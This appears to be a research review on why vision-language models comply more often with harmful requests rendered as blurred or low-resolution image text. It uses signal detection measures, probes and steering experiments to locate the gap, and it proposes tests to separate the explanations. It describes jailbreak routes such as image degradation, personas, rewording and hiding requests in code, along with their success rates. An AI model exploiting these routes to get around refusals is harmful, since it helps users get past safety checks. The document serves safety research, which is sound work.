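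A refusal curve plotted against clarity also has a slope and a halfway point, but its horizontal axis measures legibility rather than evidence of harm, so the slope isn't d′ and the halfway point isn't *c*. To apply the FlipAct method, a researcher could use requests that range from plainly safe to plainly harmful, as Gondil's five levels do, and plot refusals against level of harm at each of two fixed levels of clarity, one sharp and one blurred. A flatter curve for blurred images would mean the model had lost sensitivity to harm. If the curve moved towards more harmful requests without becoming flatter, the model would seem to demand more evidence of harm before refusing.

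Even that shift would have two possible causes. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* points out that in most two-choice tasks, biased perception and biased decisions shift the curve in the same way. Blur might make all requests, harmful and harmless, look more innocent by the same small amount. The curve would then move just as if the model had raised its cut-off, so refusals alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two causes.

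Dong and colleagues also showed that the criterion can move without a change in sensitivity. They made copies of four models, shifted the copies' internal activity towards "Yes", and trained the original models to imitate them. On FlipAct, the criterion moved towards acting in all four models, with no significant change in sensitivity. On six other tests, it moved in the same direction in all 23 comparisons they could score. Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised sensitivity as well as moving the criterion. These experiments didn't involve harmful requests, but they make a change in criterion alone a realistic explanation.

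Part of a model's apparent reluctance may be a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues tested this by reversing the question, for example by asking whether using a tool would be a mistake. In 4 of 16 models, this preference accounted for most of the apparent reluctance. A comprehension test that asks whether a request is harmful has the same weakness, so it should also ask whether the request is harmless.

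### Caution with clear images

In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) studied cases where models declined to answer although the image was clear. They asked three vision-language models ordinary questions about pictures, first with a standard instruction and then with one to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B never abstained with the standard instruction, but with the cautious one it abstained on 28% to 56% of the questions, depending on the test.

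Gupta and Chakraborty then measured how much the picture affected the first word of each response by comparing the model's score for that word with the clear picture and with a heavily blurred copy. The picture still affected the first word when the model abstained. Two measures of uncertainty, based on how the model spread probability over possible next words, were similar whether it answered or abstained. They conclude that the models still detect the answer in the picture when they decline to give it.

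This looks like a change in criterion, but the measurements don't fully establish that. When a model abstains, its first word is part of the abstention rather than an answer. The blur test therefore shows that the picture influenced the abstention, but it doesn't show that the model had kept the correct answer.

In a further experiment, Gupta and Chakraborty suppressed internal activity associated with abstaining. On one set of open questions, Qwen3-VL's correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and its wrong ones from 5% to 10%, which supports their conclusion. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, correct answers rose from 41% to 68%, but wrong ones rose from 3% to 33%. The additional answers were about as likely to be wrong as right, as they would be if the model were guessing. The model may have abstained on many of those questions because it couldn't tell whether the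 object was present.

The study doesn't show how blur changes refusals of harmful requests. All its questions were harmless, the models abstained for lack of evidence rather than because of harm, and it used only one strength of blur, to measure the picture's influence. But it does suggest that a model can become more or less reluctant to answer without an obvious change in its uncertainty. A test of blurred harmful requests therefore shouldn't substitute uncertainty about the next word for d′ or *c*.

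### What should happen to harmless requests

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of risky-sounding harmless ones when the images are sharp. When the images are blurred, it refuses only 70% of the harmful ones. The following table shows the refusal rate that each of three explanations predicts for the harmless requests.

| Condition | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | *c* |
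|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp images | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Blurred: the model demands more evidence | 70% | 5.5% | 2.12 | 0.54 |
| Blurred: harm is harder to see | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Blurred: harmful and harmless requests look more alike | 70% | 47% | 0.61 | −0.22 |

If blur raises the amount of evidence the model needs before it refuses, the model should refuse far fewer harmless requests. If blur only hides the harm in harmful requests, the refusal rate for harmless requests should stay the same. If blur also makes harmless requests look more suspicious, perhaps because the model can no longer rule out a harmful reading, that rate should rise. With 200 harmless requests, a refusal rate of 20% has a sampling error of about 5.5 points either way, so an experiment of that size could distinguish these predictions.

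The harmless requests need to be chosen carefully. A model may refuse a harmless request because of an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about ending a computer process. If blur hides that word, the model will refuse fewer harmless requests, which would also happen if it demanded more evidence of harm. Counting refusals only when the model can read a request's decisive words would reduce this problem. Including harmless requests without alarming words would also help show whether the model starts refusing blurred images in general.

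Blur could also change d′ and *c* together. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, describes the textbook expectation that a poorer stimulus lowers d′ without changing *c*, but people don't always fit this pattern. In *Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance*, participants identified letters in visual noise while one category, consonants or vowels, appeared 80% of the time. This biased them towards the common category, and adding noise could reduce that bias.

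Song and colleagues didn't measure how often the models in their resolution study refused matched harmless requests, so their results can't show whether the models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or needed more evidence of harm before refusing. Their overload account predicts the first, a loss of sensitivity. But models that were less sure of what they had read, and so needed more evidence before refusing, could have complied with just as many harmful requests.

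Qwen3-VL-32B's compliance rose from 46.4% at 300 DPI to 80.9% at 120 DPI. If every other response was a refusal, *z*(*H*) fell by about 0.96. This could mean that *c* rose by 0.96 and d′ stayed the same, or that d′ fell by 0.96 and *c* stayed the same. If the model had refused 10% of harmless requests in the same role-play at 300 DPI, it should refuse about 1% at 120 DPI in the first case and still 10% in the second. Song and colleagues didn't compare refusals of harmless requests at the two resolutions.

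They report a refusal rate for only one set of harmless requests, the 300 questions about documents that they used to check the instruction to transcribe and assess the text. The models refused none of them. These questions contain so little evidence of harm that a model would answer them with almost any cut-off, so the zero refusal rate reveals little about d′ or *c*.

### Unequal spread and other limits

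The formulas for d′ and *c* assume that evidence of harm varies equally among harmful and harmless requests, but it may vary more among harmful ones because some are blatant and others subtle. A researcher can check this by measuring *H* and *F* at several cut-offs and plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*). The plot is a straight line with a slope of 1 if the variation is equal, and the slope is below 1 if the evidence varies more among harmful requests.

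Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 in three small language models, testing how well the probability each model gave its answers to factual questions separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Nobody seems to have measured comparable slopes for refusals of blurred requests. If the slope were 0.6, raising the cut-off by one standard deviation of the harmless requests would lower *z*(*F*) by 1 and *z*(*H*) by only 0.6. The calculated d′ would then rise by 0.4 even though the model was no better at recognising harm.

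Some of Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning, the blank image raised *c* by 0.95 and d′ by 0.36. A higher cut-off alone would produce both changes if the slope were about 0.68. The same explanation doesn't work for Pixtral, whose d′ fell, because a higher cut-off raises the calculated d′ when the slope is below 1. Zhang and colleagues also checked each kind of request separately, without assuming equal spread. The direction of change agreed with the shift in *c* wherever both were clear.

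Once the slope, *s*, is known, a different measure of sensitivity allows for unequal spread:

*d*ₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)) × (*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*))

(Cacioli's text multiplies *z*(*H*) by *s* instead, evidently a slip, because the result then changes when only the cut-off moves.) Estimating *s* requires several cut-offs at each level of clarity. Different system prompts could produce them, but only if the prompts don't change sensitivity. In Cacioli's experiment, a prompt for caution lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25 and hardly moved the criterion.

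A more basic problem is that unreadable images can change the calculated d′ and *c* even when the model treats readable requests the same way. Suppose blur makes 30% of requests illegible, and the model treats the rest exactly as it treats sharp ones, refusing 90% of the harmful and 20% of the harmless. If illegible requests count as not refused, the overall refusal rates are 63% and 14%. The calculated d′ then falls from 2.12 to 1.41, and *c* rises from −0.22 to 0.37. Counting refusals, answers and failures to read separately is therefore as important here as it is for fitting the refusal curve.

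In commercial systems, a separate filter may block a request before the model responds. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter blocked 17.4% of risky-sounding harmless requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%, so nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals came from the filter. A *c* calculated from all these refusals would describe the filter and the model together, and blur might affect each differently. Researchers can avoid this by recording blocked requests separately or by running open models without filters, as Zhang and colleagues did.

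## Where in the model the gap could arise

Refusal rates can show that a model refuses blurred requests less often, but not where in the model the change happens. The model may recognise the harm too late to affect its response, or recognise it in time and still not refuse. A third possibility is that words that arrive as image tokens influence refusal less than the same words typed, even when the model can read them. These explanations overlap, since the weaker influence of image tokens could also delay recognition, but they predict different activity inside the model and suggest different ways of restoring refusals.

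Researchers test such explanations by examining hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers, often several thousand, that a language model holds for one token at one layer. Each layer updates it with information from that token and the tokens before it. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as harmfulness, from these numbers. A common kind multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight from a list *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

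*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the hidden states and see whether the responses change.

### Recognising harm too late

Song and colleagues propose that the model becomes overloaded because it deciphers the text first and has too little capacity left to judge whether the text is harmful. They compare this to a pun that people have to sound out before they notice its second meaning.

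The gap could arise because a standard language model has a fixed number of layers. It performs the same number of operations on each token at each layer, however hard the text is to read. If it needs more layers to work out the words, fewer remain for judging the request. Song and colleagues develop this explanation, citing earlier work that places refusal mechanisms in the early layers. They suggest that the harm in a blurred request becomes apparent only after those layers have finished.

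Their main evidence comes from probes. They collected 120 harmful and 120 harmless texts, trained a separate probe for each layer on 80% of them, and kept the rest for testing. They also applied the probes to images of requests. Sharp images of harmful requests already scored as harmful in the early layers. Images of harmful requests at intermediate resolutions, where compliance was highest, scored much like harmless requests in the early layers and separated from them only in deeper ones.

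Late recognition would produce this pattern, but so could probes trained on typed text that transfer badly to blurred images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* shows how this can happen. In one Gemma 3 model, the hidden states for both safe and unsafe images lay far towards the "refuse" side of a scale derived from typed requests. The researchers estimated what the states for images have in common by averaging those for randomly coloured pictures, then subtracted that average. The states for unsafe images then moved towards those for refused typed requests, and the states for safe images moved towards those for accepted ones. The correction also improved the separation between safe and unsafe images in a Qwen3-VL and an InternVL model.

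Blurred requests may have scored differently from sharp ones because the offset depends on resolution. An offset that was the same for every image couldn't explain the difference. The offset may also fade in deeper layers. A researcher could test this by running the probes on harmless requests at the same low resolution. If those also scored lower than their sharp versions in the early layers, blur would be lowering scores in general rather than hiding the harm.

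The probes' cut-off is another weakness. Song and colleagues label a request harmful when its estimated probability of being harmful exceeds one half. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) used the same default cut-off for harmfulness probes in four text models, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. When the researchers moved the probes to closely related models, the range rose to 38% to 68%. If a cut-off is this unreliable across sets of typed prompts, it is a poor guide to images. Measuring how well the scores separate harmful from harmless requests at the same clarity would be more informative than counting how many exceed one half.

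Which token the probe reads also matters. The paper's main text describes the last token of the model's response, while its appendix mentions the last token without specifying that it belongs to the response. If the probe read the response, the harm it detected could have come from the answer itself. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that text models showed signs of recognising harm while writing an answer even when they had shown none after reading the request. Evidence for late recognition has to come from hidden states before the first word of the answer.

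Even a sound probe result would not show whether blur delays only the model's recognition of harm or all of its reading. A probe for a neutral property, such as whether a request concerns money or chemistry, would help distinguish the two. If blur delayed both probe results by the same number of layers, late reading would explain the delay, and we would not need to assume that reading competes with judging harm.

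A delay of a few layers also seems too short to explain some models' behaviour. The two open Qwen3-VL models in the study were "thinking" editions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. At their peaks, they still complied with most of the requests. If such a model recognised the harm only in its last layers at the end of the prompt, it could still act on that while writing its reasoning. To comply, it would have to keep missing the harm well into its reasoning, or recognise the harm and comply anyway.

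### What padding rules out

A low-resolution image becomes fewer tokens, so the model performs fewer operations on it. When Song and colleagues padded low-resolution images with blank space, Qwen3-VL's total number of tokens rose about eightfold, from roughly 113,500 to 905,500. Its compliance rate barely changed, from 67.4% to 69.4%, but was only 35.1% for sharp images that used almost exactly as many tokens as the padded ones.

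The result is strong evidence that the total number of tokens isn't the cause. It also rules out the most literal form of overload, in which the model is short of computation, because eight times as many tokens should then have helped.

Song and colleagues go further and say the test proves that the difficulty of decoding the text is responsible. But the padding was blank, so the words still occupied as few tokens as before. The model could have too few tokens that carry text even when it has plenty in total. Enlarging the low-resolution image, so that its unclear letters cover as many tokens as sharp letters do, would test this directly. The blur experiment comes close, because blurred images keep all their tokens and compliance with them was almost as high. Together, the two experiments make any shortage of tokens an unlikely explanation, but neither measures how difficult the text was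 for the model to decode.

Song and colleagues also considered whether blurred images are so unlike the training data that the model processes them abnormally. They plotted the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-32B in two dimensions with a method that places similar states close together. Images at 45 to 90 DPI were mixed in with sharp ones, while images at 15 and 30 DPI formed separate clusters. They conclude that the model treats images at 45 to 90 DPI as normal input. The plot suggests that these images aren't processed like noise, but it reduces thousands of numbers to two, so a small shift along the one direction that matters for refusal could easily not show up.

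### Recognising harm without refusing

A model could also recognise harm equally well in blurred and sharp requests, yet still not refuse the blurred ones. This requires the model to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence from typed requests that models do this.

The study compared the model's hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the markers that developers place between the user's message and the model's reply. The study first located the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which group the model's mistakes resembled. Harmful requests that the model had accepted resembled other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but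 resembled other accepted requests at the end of the whole input. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful internally and still answer it.

The researchers then calculated a direction for each property. The harmfulness direction is the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones:

*v* = mean(*h* for harmful requests) − mean(*h* for harmless requests)

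The refusal direction is the equivalent difference between refused and accepted requests. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Zhao and colleagues report in a presentation of the study that the similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the hidden states of harmless requests made the models refuse them. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The models normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

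The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the one for the refusal direction. "No" is also a word of refusal, so the refusal direction might have produced it without showing anything about the model's judgment. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, and the researchers accepted in reply that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level by producing words associated with refusal.

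The harmfulness direction may partly measure whether a request ends in a question mark or a full stop. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured the direction at the last token of the instruction in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, its values depended largely on which token that was. A test with images can avoid this problem by putting the same typed instruction after every image and reading the hidden state at the end of that instruction.

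Different ways of defeating refusals also affect the two signals differently. Chua and colleagues examined three kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B:

- Giving the model a persona left the harm signal in place and suppressed the refusal signal.
- Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal but activated the refusal signal.
- Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both.

The persona result is the closest evidence of a weak link between recognising harm and refusing. Song and colleagues' role-play scenarios may work in the same way, in which case the link was already weak before any blurring. The rewording attacks succeeded, so a model can evidently show a refusal signal after reading a request and still comply. This is a reason for caution in using the signal to measure refusal.

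Chua and colleagues also trained models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together, both after reading a request and while answering it. This reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of about 4.7, which suggests that strengthening the link between the two signals helps. However, the training also taught the models to explicitly refuse harmful requests, which could account for part of the improvement.

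### A parallel with languages

Models often refuse a request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. This resembles the effect of blur, which also changes a request's form but not its meaning. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for the cause in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. They used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages.

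In the middle of the network, the harm direction was nearly the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the others. The change in hidden states that accompanied refusal was almost unrelated to the harm direction, with a similarity of at most 0.10 at any layer. This change was largest in the final layers. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in all six languages and that the weaker refusals arise later in the network.

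They tested this by adding the harm direction to the hidden states at every step while the model wrote its response. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size led to refusals in about 13% of cases. When the harm direction was added during a single step, its effect disappeared before the final layer. In this model, refusal seems to develop over the course of the response rather than in one pass through the layers.

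These results don't fully exclude a problem with detection. The harm signal was at least one and a half times as strong in English as in any of the other languages, and probes detected harm about seven percentage points more accurately in English. Adding the harm direction strengthens a weak signal, so it would restore refusals whether the signal was too weak or the model was failing to act on it. Blur could weaken the signal in a similar way, and a probe that only tests whether harm is detectable wouldn't measure how strong the remaining signal is.

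The experiment also offers some support for late recognition. Adding the harm direction at layer 8 of Sarvam-30B's 19 layers restored refusal in 93% of cases, but adding it at layer 12 did so in only 47%, and at layer 14 in 29%. Information about harm apparently has to be present by about the middle of the network to have its full effect. If blur delayed it beyond that point, refusals would fall even though a probe in a deeper layer would still detect the harm. However, Sarvam-30B takes only text input, and nobody has located such a cutoff for blurred requests.

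Evidence from models that take images is more limited. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) paired the same unsafe image with two typed prompts that had the same intent, one openly harmful and the other innocently worded. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the hidden states for the two versions were close together on a scale of meaning but well apart on a scale of refusal. A model can therefore represent two inputs as similar in meaning but be much readier to refuse one of them. However, a single scale can't capture everything about meaning, and the images in this study were not degraded.

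### How text in an image reaches refusal

The difference between typed and blurred requests may come from the image route. Li and colleagues studied this route in their ten open models by looking for individual neurons that cause refusal. A neuron here is one of the millions of numbers a model calculates in its layers.

The researchers began with neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests that the model refused and safe requests that it answered. They set each neuron to its average value for safe requests and measured how much this lowered the probability that the response would begin with a refusal. They kept only neurons whose effect clearly exceeded that of randomly chosen ones. Because other neurons can compensate for a missing one, they switched off the neurons they had found and searched again, for three rounds in all.

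With typed requests, the search found between 48 and 130 safety neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. With harmful pictures and a neutral typed question, it found between zero and nine. Switching off the neurons found with typed requests lowered refusals of direct harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average and refusals of harmful pictures by 20 points. Switching off those found with pictures had no consistent effect on new examples. These models seem to refuse harmful pictures partly through the same neurons they use to refuse typed requests.

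Li and colleagues suggest that harmful words in an image reactivate this text machinery once the model has read them. That would explain why the models refused clear harmful text in images more often than harmful pictures. The inference from refusal rates is reasonable, but the main experiments switched off neurons for typed harmful requests and for pictures, not for harmful words that appeared only in images. Switching off the neurons may also remove a model's usual refusal phrases without changing its decision to refuse, and this was the main effect in some models.

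If they are right, blur might stop words from activating the safety neurons while the words are still readable. A researcher could test this by recording the neurons' activity and the model's transcription accuracy as the image gets less clear. If the activity fell while the decisive words were still readable, the researcher could give the model a blurred request and set the neurons to the values they take when the image is sharp. If the model began refusing again, that would show that much of the loss of refusals arises between the image and these neurons.

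Training could also help test whether the gap arises in the image route. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to respond to images of text as it responds to the same text when typed. Its score on images of long documents rose from 35.10 to 54.02, almost as high as with typed text. They didn't test refusals. If a model trained this way on harmless documents refused blurred harmful requests more often, but typed ones no more or less often than before, the image route would be a likely source of the gap. If refusals of typed requests also rose, the training might just have made the model more cautious.

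### How a blank image changes the decision

An image can also affect refusal without carrying any part of the request. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image can shift a model's criterion, and they ran four tests to find where in the model the image acts.

The simplest test uses input order. These models process tokens from left to right, so an image placed after a typed request can't affect the hidden states of the request's tokens. The criterion still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order, so the image must have acted on something after the request, such as the closing markers or the response.

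In another test, the researchers left the image in place but prevented all later tokens from drawing information from it. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused. The figures for Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL come from 100 harmless requests each.

| Model and requests | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
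| LLaVA Mixed, harmful | 87.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46 | 82 | 55 |
| Kimi-VL, harmless | 10 | 26 | 17 |

Blocking moved refusals back towards the text-only level in every model, although the change in Kimi-VL could be due to chance. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image influenced refusals across the first 27 of 36 layers, and blocking only the last nine made no clear difference. In both LLaVA models, the image came before the request, so blocking also changed how the models processed the request.

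Zhang and colleagues then measured the refusal signal that Zhao's group had identified, at the last token before the response. Changes in the signal predicted 56% of the change in refusals in Qwen3-VL-8B and 81% in LLaVA Clean. In MiMo-VL, the signal changed in the right direction but predicted about twice the actual change in refusals. In Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed, the signal hardly changed, although refusals did. A refusal signal from text models evidently does not fully predict refusals when an image is present.

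In the final test, the researchers edited the hidden state of Qwen3-VL-8B directly. They calculated the average change that the blank image made to the hidden state of the last input token at layer 18. Adding this change to 100 harmless typed requests without the image raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it from requests with the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. Editing the hidden state at one token thus reproduced about half of the image's effect.

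Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether the image changes the model's judgment of harm. Their blocking test would be useless for a request written in an image, because blocking the image would hide the request, but their editing test would transfer well. A researcher could calculate the average difference between the hidden states for blurred and sharp images of harmless requests, then subtract it from the hidden states for blurred harmful ones. If refusals returned, blur would be producing a general shift unrelated to the harm in a particular request, which would point to a change in criterion.

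Measuring the harm signal and the refusal signal on the same blurred images would help distinguish between the explanations. For requests the model can still transcribe, the table shows the pattern of signals expected under each explanation just before the model responds.

| Explanation | Harm signal | Refusal signal | What should restore refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late recognition | Weak until the deeper layers | Weak | More steps between reading and answering |
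| Weak link | As strong as with sharp text | Weak | Strengthening the refusal signal alone |
| Words in images don't reach the text machinery | Weak at every layer | Weak | The same words typed |
| General shift caused by blur | Still separates harmful from harmless | Lower for both kinds of request | Subtracting the average effect of blur |

No published study has measured both signals for blurred harmful requests. The failed-combination hypothesis predicts that a model can't paraphrase the request correctly, so researchers can test it by asking for a paraphrase, without examining hidden states.

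### The transcribe-first prompt

The most effective way to restore refusals so far has been to instruct models to transcribe the text in the image, decide whether it is harmful, and refuse if it is. When Song and colleagues did this, Qwen3-VL's compliance fell from 67.4% to about 4%, and responses became 102% longer on average.

Transcription could overcome both late recognition and a weak image route, because the harmful words would reach the model's early layers as text, the form that safety training mostly used. In a language model, what a layer computes about one token is available to later tokens only at deeper layers. If the model deciphers a word at layer 30, its early layers don't receive the result unless the model writes the word down, which turns it into an ordinary text token that passes through every layer.

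But transcription alone probably can't explain a fall to 4%. Qwen3-VL complied with 31.4% of the same role-play requests when they were typed and 35.1% when they appeared in sharp images. If transcription only turned blurred words back into text, compliance should have fallen to roughly one of those levels. Song and colleagues describe the prompt as restoring the model's own defences, but it made the model comply far less often than it had with clear requests. Clearer text can account for around 36 points of the drop of about 63, and something else has to account for the other 27.

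The instruction to judge the text and refuse is the obvious candidate for the source of the gap. Like some system prompts, it could lower the criterion for refusal, so that the model refuses requests it would otherwise answer, however clear the input is. In a smaller test, the prompt also reduced Doubao's compliance with full-resolution images in unusual lettering from 3.8% to 1.0%. There were no false refusals on the 300 harmless document questions, but this doesn't rule out a lower criterion, because even a strict model would have little reason to refuse them.

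Safety instructions alone seem to work less well on images than on typed text. *Safe in Its Own Words* tested three reasoning models, under the same safety guidance, on harmful requests in both forms. LLaVA-CoT complied with none of the typed requests but with 51.5% of those in images. R1-OneVision complied with 25.3% of the typed requests and 39.2% of those in images, and MiMo-VL-7B-RL with 2.0% and 21.0%. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) reports that models drew little information from harmful text in images when the typed query was harmless, and that adding a safety prompt didn't correct this. Rewriting the query to include what the image showed made safe and unsafe inputs easier to tell apart inside the model.

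Transcription and the safety instruction may therefore reinforce each other, with transcription turning the request into text and the instruction making the model stricter about that text. This would explain why the combination is so effective, but Song and colleagues tested the two only together.

### Separating transcription from the safety instruction

Separating them requires several versions of the prompt. Each should use the same blurred images and, for comparison, sharp ones:

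- Answer the request directly.
- Transcribe the text and then answer, with no mention of harm.
- Judge whether the text is harmful and refuse if it is, without transcribing it.
- Transcribe, judge and refuse if necessary, as in the original prompt.
- Judge something unrelated to harm, such as whether the text is formal, and then answer.
- Describe the layout of the image at about the length of a transcription, and then answer.

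A model has to read an input to judge whether it is harmful, so the safety instruction may also make it read more carefully. The question about formality tests for this. If judging formality restored refusals as well as judging harm did, careful reading would be enough to restore them. Having the model describe the layout tests whether just writing more before answering makes a difference.

If transcription restores the influence of the words, transcribing without mentioning harm should lower Qwen3-VL's compliance from 67% to about 31%, its rate for typed requests. If compliance stays near 67%, late recognition and a weak image route both become less likely explanations, because the words would have re-entered the model as text without restoring refusals. With 770 requests, sampling error is too small to confuse these outcomes. If the safety instruction works mainly by making the model stricter,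 it should also lower compliance with sharp images.

Every version also needs harmless requests that sound risky and use the same role-play, to show whether the role-play changes the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or its threshold for refusing.

Responses need more detailed scoring than a single safe-or-unsafe label. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) judges separately whether a response recognises the harm and whether it withholds the requested help. A response can then recognise the harm and refuse, recognise it and comply, refuse without showing that the model understood the harm, or miss the harm and answer, for example by addressing only the innocent surface meaning. If blurred requests mostly produced responses that recognised the harm and complied, the fault would lie in the link between recognition and refusal. A response that never mentions the harm is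 less informative, because the model may have recognised it without saying so. The judges should also ignore the transcription, since it repeats the harmful request whether or not the model goes on to answer it.

To test how much depends on the image, a researcher could have a model transcribe a blurred request, then type the transcription, errors included, into a new conversation with no safety instruction, much as Ge did with rendered articles. If the model refused its own transcriptions much more often than the blurred images, the words it could read would be enough to trigger refusal. The lower refusal rate for images would then have to come from receiving the words as an image or from how carefully the model read them when answering. If it complied equally often with both, the transcriptions might be missing the words that made the requests harmful.
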